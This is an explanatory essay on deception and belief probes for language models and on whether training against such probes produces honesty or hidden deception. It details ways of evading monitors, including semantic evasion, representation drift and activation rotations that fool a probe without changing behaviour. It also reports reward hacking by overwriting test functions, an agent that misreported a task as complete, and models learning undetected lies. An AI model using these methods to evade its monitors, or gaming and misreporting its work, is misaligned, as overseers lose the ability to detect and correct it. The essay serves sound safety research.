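# How training against probes can hide what an AI model believes and what it aims at

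## What probes read: beliefs, goals and deception

A language model converts text into numbers, transforms them through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to deceive its user. AI safety researchers use probes because the text alone often isn't enough to determine these properties. A false answer reads the same whether the model lacked the right answer or had it and wrote something else, but the activations may differ.

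Once a probe works, a developer might also use it in training, by running it on each answer the model writes and lowering the reward whenever the probe signals deception. The model may then stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving in a way the probe no longer detects. The second outcome leaves the developer worse off than before, with the same bad behaviour and a probe that misses it. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens, mostly since 2025 and mostly on small models with public weights. How to interpret their results depends a good deal on what the probe was measuring.

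### From activations to a score

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then revises every vector, partly with information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk probed in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vector at the last word of a sentence can draw on all the other words. If the model computes whether "The earth is round" is true, the result should therefore appear at "round", as Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Many probes read the vector there, while others average the vectors of all the tokens.

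Call one such vector h. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so that p looks like a probability. One can picture w as a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction and ignores everything else about them.

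To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels (say, 1 for true and 0 for false), runs the model on each, stores h, and adjusts w and b until p is high for texts labeled 1 and low for texts labeled 0. The model's own weights stay fixed. Goel and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the layer whose probe did best on held-out examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks, compared probes to thermometers and required that the measurement never influence the model. A training scheme that uses the probe's score as a reward breaks this condition by design.

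Probes are kept simple because a larger classifier, though it would often fit the labels better, might succeed through its own abilities and so reveal little about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its new accuracy from the original. A probe that learns random labels nearly as well as real ones has memorised its examples. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and non-linear probes tend to do badly, though the check suits properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences.

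### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

To turn p into a decision, whoever runs the probe picks a threshold and treats every score above it as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set the threshold so that 5% of the harmless examples in a validation set would trigger the alarm.

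Many papers report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank the cases in reverse. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) preferred the AUROC for comparing how separable lies and truths are inside a model because it needs no threshold. They concede that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false alarms.

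A probe can have a high AUROC but still miss most false claims when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out chores in simulated email, shopping and music applications, identified the runs in which an agent misreported what it had done, and trained a probe to detect false claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless turns raised an alarm, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These rates are rough because the sample is small. A service with a million harmless turns a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms at the 5% setting, and at the 1% setting, if the rates held, the probe would miss most of the false claims.

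(There is also an oddity in that set-up. The runs came from a Gemini model, and Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. So their probe worked on the activations of a model processing someone else's deception, which may or may not resemble those of the deceiver.)

### Information that is present and information that matters

A high AUROC shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not whether the model uses that information. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing. For example, Goel and colleagues gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong intermediate result into the context. A linear probe detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. One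 possible reason is that the signal saturates, reaching full strength whenever an error is present, whether or not the model later recovers from it.

So a useful definition of a model's beliefs has to mention behaviour. Here, a belief representation means activations that encode what the model takes to be true and that its behaviour depends on. A goal representation means activations that encode the outcomes the model's actions are selected to bring about.

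Beliefs and goals need separate names because people with the same belief can act in opposite ways. Suppose two guests at a party both believe that the last train leaves at 11:40. One wants to get home and puts on her coat at 11:20. The other wants an excuse to stay and deliberately keeps talking until midnight. An observer who knew only their belief about the train could not predict what either guest would do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point about language models. Having more true beliefs helps a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive.

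In their illustration of a model's belief, a user is about to go out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher has found the activations that mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and pushes them towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, those activations were functioning as a belief. This is a thought experiment, but in 2023 Marks and Tegmark attempted similar interventions, altering candidate truth representations while a model judged simple factual statements.

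In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require a goal representation to form before the action starts, allow different means in different surroundings, and last while the action goes on. They tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose prompt listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones) whose outputs carried the next sub-task. Three tokens before the model began to write the relevant code, a description decoded from these outputs matched the upcoming operation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the outputs from a Python program into a run where the model was writing C++, it carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. A judge model did the scoring and gave credit for partial implementations.

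That is good evidence for something goal-like, because the objective carried over even though the code was different. But the goal was modest, since the prompt stated it and it lasted only a few lines of code. An overseer worried about deception would want to know about aims that nobody wrote into the prompt and that last across many tasks.

A model's plans are distinct from its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that predicted an agent's next move in a navigation task with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. For sequences of five moves, the best accuracy was about 7%, still well above chance. But moves don't correspond one-to-one with goals, so a probe that predicts an agent's moves has not necessarily identified its goal.

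### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a representation in a model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that a given model may have no representation that meets them, in which case they think talking about the model's beliefs would not be very helpful.

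Accuracy means that what the probe decodes should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This is a weak test because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and in those sentences truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, being commonly believed, or being true and free of negation. Levinstein and Herrmann showed how much this can matter by training probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using plain statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. A probe at the last layer was right 82.6% of the time on unseen scientific facts, but only 40.8% of the time on negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 52.6%.

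Coherence asks that the decoded beliefs fit together. Rephrasing a sentence should leave the answer alone, and a model that strongly believes a statement should strongly disbelieve its negation. One attraction of this standard is that it needs no truth labels. Burns and colleagues built a method on it in 2022, contrast-consistent search, which takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe to minimise

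(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the right-hand term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached very low loss but were right between 50% and 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to identify which sentence of the pair contained the negation.

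Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence alone cannot single out truth, although checking a wider range of logical combinations will rule out some properties that resemble it. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as "true".

Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require this for the interpreter's convenience. A model might track truth with a different direction for each topic, and nobody could then read its beliefs on a new topic with any confidence. They cite some weak evidence that this happens from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth sometimes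 differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The second half of the definition of a belief representation is that the model must rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when working out what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann explain the need for this requirement with a story about an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip makes excellent forecasts. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes, since the uncle buys shares on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn the model's activations into accurate verdicts by a method the model itself never uses. Testing for use means intervening, as in the umbrella case, and the result can be hard to interpret because a belief's effects depend on the goal it combines with.

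The accuracy figures above are for one model from 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to yield better probes. But the conceptual worry applies to newer models too. As long as researchers can train probes only on sentences they can label, some property other than truth may fit the labels equally well.

### What a deception probe measures

Deception is a mismatch between what a model takes to be true and what it says or leaves out. A model can therefore deceive with true statements, and a false statement may be an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a user wanted some songs added and others removed in a music application. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the additions but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Every sentence in such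 a report can be accurate, so a probe for false statements might not flag it. A probe for goals would not show whether the report was deceptive either, since an agent might leave out the removals to protect itself or just to finish.

A deception probe is meant to directly detect a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes, so it doesn't cleanly measure either beliefs or goals. Its score can drop because the model has started saying what it believes, or because the model has come to believe the false statement it was already making.

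Training such a probe requires examples of the mismatch, which are hard to find. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a common recipe, which follows earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each of its 306 training pairs states the same true fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Only the instruction differs, so the probe learns whatever changes in the activations when the model is told to play a dishonest speaker. The method assumes that something similar changes when a model deceives without being told to. At test time, the probe scores every token of a response, and the average is the response's deception score.

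Probes detected deception well at first. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports that the probes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in February 2025 had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not used to train them. These figures are a baseline, because nothing in the models' training had rewarded them for avoiding detection by the probes.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared their lie detector's scores for different answers to one question. The score depended heavily on whether the answer was true, but it also depended to some extent on accidental features, enough that a person could write an answer by hand that fooled the detector. They call this a manual and subjective analysis of a single example. But a training run generates thousands of answers and reinforces those that score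 well, so it might well reinforce answers that exploit the same weakness. Jayabahu also argues that a probe fitted only where honesty is expected cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the task calls for.

### The training that applies the pressure

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour with further training.

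In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Wong and colleagues used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. At each step their model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. In their programming tasks, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests, but the model could exploit a loophole by overwriting the function that ran them. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. A natural remedy is to subtract points whenever a probe detects reward hacking, which makes the probe part of what the model is trained on.

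In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these judgements and then supplies the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a second model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A lie detector can also influence which answer is marked as better.

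Both kinds of training can push a model a long way from where it started, sometimes into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers commonly hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The training then maximises

reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives an output y, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference model, usually a copy from before training. The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. (DPO has no separate penalty term, but a β in its formula plays the same role.) The penalty has no term for activations, only for output probabilities, and two networks can write nearly the same things while differing internally.

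### What counts as obfuscation

Obfuscation is a training outcome in which the bad behaviour persists but the monitor no longer flags it. To show that a model has hidden something from a probe, a researcher needs separate evidence that the behaviour persists, that the probe's score has fallen, and that the network still contains the information the probe previously detected.

Evidence about the behaviour has to come from outside the probe. In the programming tasks of Wong and colleagues, researchers can check whether the submitted code overwrites the test function. Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's report with a log of what the agent had done and which results it had received by that point. Without such a record, researchers can't tell whether a probe detects no deception because the model has become honest or because it has learned to hide its deception.

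To show that the score has fallen, a researcher applies the original probe, with its original threshold, to the trained model and counts how many of the bad cases it still flags. The score can fall in two ways. In semantic evasion, the model writes outputs that the probe already misjudged before training, like the hand-made answer that fooled Cundy and Gleave's detector. In representation evasion, the same text no longer produces the activations that the probe detects. Wong and colleagues distinguish the two by also running the text through the original model. If the probe misses the case there too, the evasion is semantic. Representation drift is the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model for the same text. A negative value means that training has changed the activations in a way that lowers the score.

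Whether the information remains is the hardest of the three to establish. The usual test is to fit a new probe to the trained model's activations and see whether it can separate the cases again. If it can, the information is still decodable, provided that the new probe has not just memorised its examples or picked up on something in the text. Even then, the result shows only that the information is present, as the arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues illustrate. To show that the model still relies on it, a researcher would have to change the recovered activations and find that the deceptive behaviour changes too. Failure is harder to interpret, because another classifier or another layer might still have worked. The model may also no longer take the statement to be false, in which case the probe is right not to flag it.

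## How a penalty on a probe changes the network

Whether a penalty on a probe leads to honesty or obfuscation depends partly on how the probe's score affects the weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a number called the loss, which the developer defines. At each step, software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It does this by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through each operation that produced it, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The adjustment takes account of exactly which activations the probe reads if the probe is one of the operations that backpropagation works through, but not if the probe only supplies a finished number.

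### Four routes from the score to the weights

The most direct option is to add the score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this while training a small model, Gemma-3-1B, on toxic internet comments, in the hope that it would learn from the comments without becoming toxic itself. They minimised

L = L_task + λ · p(h)

where L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, h is the average activation vector at layer 20, p(h) is the probe's toxicity score, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. They kept the probe fixed, so only the language model could change.

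A developer can instead put the probe's score into the reward. Wong and colleagues subtracted points for suspected reward hacking, trying both a penalty proportional to the score and a flat penalty for any score above a threshold. The score can also add to the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to retract or correct claims it had probably made up, and used probes to grade the corrections.

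Probes can also filter the training data. Wong and colleagues tested a version they call screening, which drops flagged answers from the training batch instead of penalising them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a filter for preference data, tested on OLMo 2 7B, which had started to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing answers, ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely they matched this average, and repeated the training without the top 30,000. This reduced harmful responses by 63%.

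Finally, developers can use the score to choose which of two answers to label as preferred. Wehner and Fritz sampled five answers to each prompt, labeled the one with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained on the pairs with DPO. In the OLMo data, many of the top-ranked pairs had the harmful answer marked as preferred. When Goodfire swapped the labels on these pairs instead of deleting them, harmful responses fell by 78%, but results on a mathematics benchmark got slightly worse.

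Developers can penalize a probe's score through both the loss and the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026) did this in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, adding the score to the loss and subtracting it from the reward. They warn that equal coefficients on the two terms don't imply equal pressure on the network, because the terms have no common unit.

Only the loss term sends a gradient through the probe. Rewards, filters and preference labels change which texts training makes more probable.

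### The score as a term in the loss

For a linear probe, the gradient takes two lines. Write z = w · h + b, so that p = sigmoid(z). The slope of the sigmoid at z is p(1 − p), and z changes with h at the rate w. By the chain rule,

gradient of λ · p(h) with respect to h = λ · p(1 − p) · w

Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the activations along −w, the direction in which the probe's score falls fastest. L_task may push them the other way.

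Suppose a network's activation vectors have only two numbers, and a probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1. On some deceptive answer the activations are h = (3, 1). Then z = 3 − 1 = 2 and p = 0.88, so the probe flags the answer. The gradient is λ · 0.105 · (1, 0), which is zero in the second coordinate. If training moves the first coordinate from 3 to −1, then z = −2 and p = 0.12, and the probe no longer flags the answer.

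The second coordinate is still 1. If honest answers have activations of (−1, −1), the old probe gives honest and deceptive answers the same score of 0.12, but a new probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 gives them 0.27 and 0.73. Any later layer that uses the second coordinate can still distinguish them too, and the model can go on deceiving. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the penalty pushes activations along one direction but not along the 4,095 perpendicular to it.

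The same push could also make the model honest. If later layers produce the deceptive answer only when the first coordinate is high, lowering that coordinate changes what the model writes. The formula is identical in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the rest of the network uses the coordinate and on whether L_task favours the deceptive text.

Training changes activations indirectly, by adjusting weights. Let J be the matrix that records how each activation in h responds to each weight. A small step of size η, taken on the penalty alone, changes h by −ηλ · p(1 − p) · JJᵀw, which may not point exactly along −w. The probe's z changes by −ηλ · p(1 − p) · |Jᵀw|², which is never positive, so the step lowers the score on that text or leaves it unchanged. But the same weights also compute the activations for every other text, so the step changes those too.

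The other complication is the factor p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 when p = 0.999, so the penalty produces almost no gradient when the probe's score for deception is close to 1. Penalising −log(1 − p) instead avoids this, since its gradient is λ · p · w. The factor p(1 − p) also vanishes when p is close to 0, which is roughly what happened in Zhou and Tao's experiments. Their probe could detect reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the activations at the end of the model's code. During training, however, the software read the activations slightly later, after an added exchange in which the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully and the answer was "Yes". At that position the score was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded step. The gradient and the penalty on the reward were therefore negligible, so the model had almost no pressure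 to evade the probe, and all three runs ended in reward hacking.

Wehner and Fritz's results for the loss term look like a mild version of the two-coordinate example. The probes they trained against had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a penalty. Newly trained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. The penalty barely reduced toxic answers, from 38% to 35% on a test of 100 prompts. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy, so differences of this size may mean little.

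### The score as a reward

Let y be an answer, π(y) the probability that the model writes it, and θ the model's weights. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward,

E[R(y, θ)] = Σ π(y) · R(y, θ)

The reward varies with y because some answers are better than others. If it includes a penalty from a probe that reads the model in training, it also varies with θ, because the same answer can produce different activations once the weights have changed. Differentiating the product gives one sum containing grad π(y) and another containing grad R(y, θ). Since grad π(y) = π(y) · grad log π(y), the result is

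grad E[R(y, θ)] = E[R(y, θ) · grad log π(y)] + E[grad R(y, θ)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any case where the parameters affect both the probabilities and the quantity being averaged. For a probe, we can call the left-hand part the text term and the right-hand part the activation term.

To estimate the text term, the software needs R only as a number for each sampled answer. The activation term measures how an answer's score would change if the weights changed but its text did not. If R is a task reward minus λ · p(h), this term equals −λ · E[p(1 − p) · Jᵀw], which is the gradient of the loss penalty with its sign reversed, because training maximizes reward and minimizes loss.

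Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, compute only the text term, which is usually the whole gradient. For example, whether a program passes its tests depends only on the program, so R doesn't contain θ and the activation term is zero. When a probe reads the model being trained, the activation term is generally not zero, but these methods still omit it.

Drawing more samples doesn't make the reward equivalent to the loss term. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates like the text term tend to be noisier. More samples reduce that noise, but they don't supply the missing activation term. To restore it, a developer would have to add the score to the loss as well, as Zhou and Tao did (though GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the two terms no longer have their original proportions). Adding the score to the loss wouldn't help if the penalty were a flat amount above a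 threshold, because the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump.

Suppose an honest answer earns 2 points and has a probe score near 0, while a deceptive answer earns 3 points and has a probe score of 0.88. If the penalty is twice the probe score, the honest answer ends up with about 2 points and the deceptive one with 1.24, so the text term makes the honest answer more common. But suppose the model occasionally writes another deceptive answer that also earns 3 points but, because of its wording, has a probe score of only 0.12. That answer ends up with 2.76 points, more than either of the others, so training makes it more common, which is called semantic evasion.

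The original deceptive answer would also get 2.76 if its activations moved from (3, 1) to (−1, 1). But at any one step, the model has only one set of activations for a given text. The algorithm compares different answers, not the same answer under different weights.

Semantic evasion requires the model to write the evasive answer at least once, since the algorithm can reinforce only what it samples, but that isn't much of an obstacle. In their programming runs, Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers per step for 400 steps, or about 100,000 answers. A wording that appeared once in 10,000 answers would turn up about ten times, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

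With a frozen copy, the activation term is exactly zero. The probe reads the activations that a fixed earlier model produces for the text, so the reward depends on the text alone. Prasad and colleagues graded their corrections this way. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, where they trained a model to write problems of a suitable difficulty for another model. They point out that their model could not raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads. Wehner and Fritz scored answers with the original model before training began, so their preference labels also depend on the text alone. A frozen copy would be useless in the loss, however, because the score of a given training text would not depend on the weights being trained, and its gradient would be zero.

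The trained model's own activations can still move when the probe reads a frozen copy. The reward just doesn't depend on where they go.

### Activations can move without a push

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a gradient through the probe as direct pressure and the effect of a reward as indirect pressure. The distinction is sound. The derivation shows that no part of a policy-gradient update favours a lower score for the same text, though that score may still change during training.

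Different activations can produce the same behaviour. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads a running vector, h, and adds its output to it. Suppose someone multiplies everything written to that vector by a matrix A, and multiplies the vector by the inverse of A wherever a layer reads it. The two operations cancel, so every layer receives the same input as before and the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. But a probe on the running vector now receives Ah instead of h.

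In the two-coordinate example, let A be a quarter turn, which sends (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The probe's score drops from 0.88 to 0.12, although the model behaves exactly as before and has lost no information. Turning the probe's weights by the same angle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), brings the score back to 0.88.

Real networks restrict the choice of A, because they normalise the vector before each layer reads it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the cancellation is exact for rotations and reflections in networks that use RMSNorm, a common method that divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotations and reflections work because they preserve that length, which most other matrices change. The change must also cover the table that turns tokens into vectors and the final matrix that produces the output. If RMSNorm also rescales each coordinate by a learned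 amount, one must first absorb that rescaling into neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains.

An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that a rotation commutes with that subtraction only if it leaves this direction unchanged or reverses it, and the quarter turn does neither. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting LayerNorm networks in an equivalent RMSNorm form. They then use the freedom to rotate to compress models as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

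So the same probe can give very different scores to networks that behave identically. If a change in the weights only rotates the running vector, π(y) stays the same for every answer. The text term therefore has no component in that direction, and a policy gradient does not push the network to rotate the vector away from the probe. But if something else rotates the vector, the KL penalty won't reverse the rotation, because it doesn't measure activations.

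Rotating all the activations would be a clumsy way to evade a probe because it also moves the activations for honest answers. In the example, it would send (−1, −1) to (1, −1) and raise the honest score from 0.12 to 0.5. A large network may be able to represent its deceptive answers differently without changing the rest, but this is a conjecture that the proof about rotations doesn't establish.

Activations can also change simply because the network uses the same weights to compute them and to choose its words. An update that makes some answer more probable changes many of those weights, which shifts the activations for other texts as a side effect. Wehner and Fritz's experiments may include an example. In one condition, a text classifier with no access to the activations chose the preferred answers. Probes trained from scratch afterwards had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 when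 a single probe had chosen the answers. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's labels encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. This is hard to reconcile with how DPO works, because the labels are fixed before training starts and nothing in DPO refers to the activations. The gap may also be partly chance, since each condition had only one run, but if the drop is real, it happened without any penalty on a probe.

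An update's side effects can matter more once the reward includes a probe. If an update happens to lower the probe's score for a deceptive answer, the penalty shrinks, and later updates will make that answer more common. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* raises this possibility and notes that it has no counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward doesn't depend on activations.

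A penalised model learns to write answers with low probe scores. The weights that make such answers likely may overlap with the weights that produce low-scoring activations, so reinforcing those answers could also lower the scores of other deceptive texts. This is speculation, and it cannot be settled by derivation because it depends on how a particular network generalises. But Wong and colleagues did find representation evasion after ordinary reward penalties, so leaving out the activation term is not guaranteed to prevent it.

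The argument also applies only to algorithms that treat the reward as a number and update the model through the probabilities it assigns to texts. It doesn't cover choices developers make between training runs. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest probe score is choosing between sets of weights, which favours any model whose activations happen to have changed in a way the probe doesn't detect.

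Only experiments can show how much longer a probe keeps working when it is used in a reward rather than in a loss. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay from the continuing dispute over whether developers should train on probes at all, lists this among the things its author doesn't know. One commenter on the essay guesses that the reward might do more damage, because a gradient through one probe will probably teach the model to evade only that probe, while evasion learned from a reward might also work against others. There is some evidence that evasion carries over between judge models. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. But all of these judges read the same text, so they may share more weaknesses than probes at different layers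 would.

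## Experiments in which the probe reads a fixed copy of the model

When a probe reads a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained can improve its score only by writing different text. It may become more honest, or it may find wordings that the probe misjudges. Experiments with this design test which happens, without the complication of activations that shift during training.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested an early version of the idea without training the model that wrote the answers. Their paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, aimed to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Reward models can make this worse, perhaps because the people whose judgements they learn from prefer answers that share their views. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to recognise sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted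 a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward.

A sycophantic model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it than when they claim to dislike it. Over 300 poems, choosing from more comments increased this difference under the original reward and reduced it under the adjusted one.

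But picking the best of 32 comments puts little pressure on a probe. The model's weights stay fixed, so a wording that happens to fool the probe on one poem is no more likely to turn up on the next. Training changes the weights, so it can make such wordings more common over many thousands of answers.

### A lie detector that helps to label answers

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with two kinds of reviewers. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't know it is a lie. Expert reviewers recognise lies but are too expensive to use for every answer. The developer therefore runs a lie detector on every answer and sends the flagged ones to the experts.

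To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave had commercial language models write a dataset called DolusChat. Each of its 65,000 examples contains a role for an AI assistant, some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Only answers that directly contradict the facts count as deceptive, so misleading omissions don't.

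The detector was a linear probe that read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data, kept another 5% for the final test, and used the rest for preference training. The probe's AUROC was 0.993.

No real reviewers took part. Instead, each answer had a reward: 1 for the truth, 2 for a lie that the detector missed, and −1 for a lie that it caught. The probability that the simulated reviewer preferred the lie was

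e^(reward for lie) / (e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth))

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper states 5% for detected lies, but that doesn't follow from its formula. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the study, gives figures that agree with the 12% in its summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*.)

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which gave them a reference model for the KL penalty. They then trained this model further, either with DPO on the pairs or with GRPO using a reward model trained on the pairs. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgments agreed with human ones 91% of the time.

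With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate on the dataset. One model trained with a 95% detector lied in 8% of its answers. Once the rate fell below about 75%, models lied in more than 85% of their answers. (The exact turning point is uncertain, since other passages of the paper put it at about 70% or 60%.)

DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates, and that share rose gradually as detectors got weaker. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training, so DPO mostly failed to make it much more deceptive, even though the reviewers rewarded undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave were somewhat surprised by the 22% figure and checked it by hand. Many of the lies were innocuous, or came from examples in which the background facts said that outsiders had taken over the assistant and were forcing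 it to lie.

### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies, and the model can't influence which ones. A lie then earns −1 with probability t and 2 otherwise, so its average reward is

t · (−1) + (1 − t) · 2 = 2 − 3t

The truth always earns 1 and a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, so lying earns more only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The reward model learns from the reviewers' choices instead of these numbers, but this raises the threshold only slightly. A lie wins its comparison with probability 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t), which is above one half when t is below about 0.38.

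The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the developer can pay for 18,000 expert reviews. If the experts pick answers at random, they catch 15% of the lies, and the average lie still earns a reward of about 1.5, more than the truth. Cundy and Gleave calculate that with a detector trained on only 300 lies, the same number of reviews could catch 80%, lowering the average lie's reward to −0.4. This calculation assumes the model doesn't learn to fool the detector.

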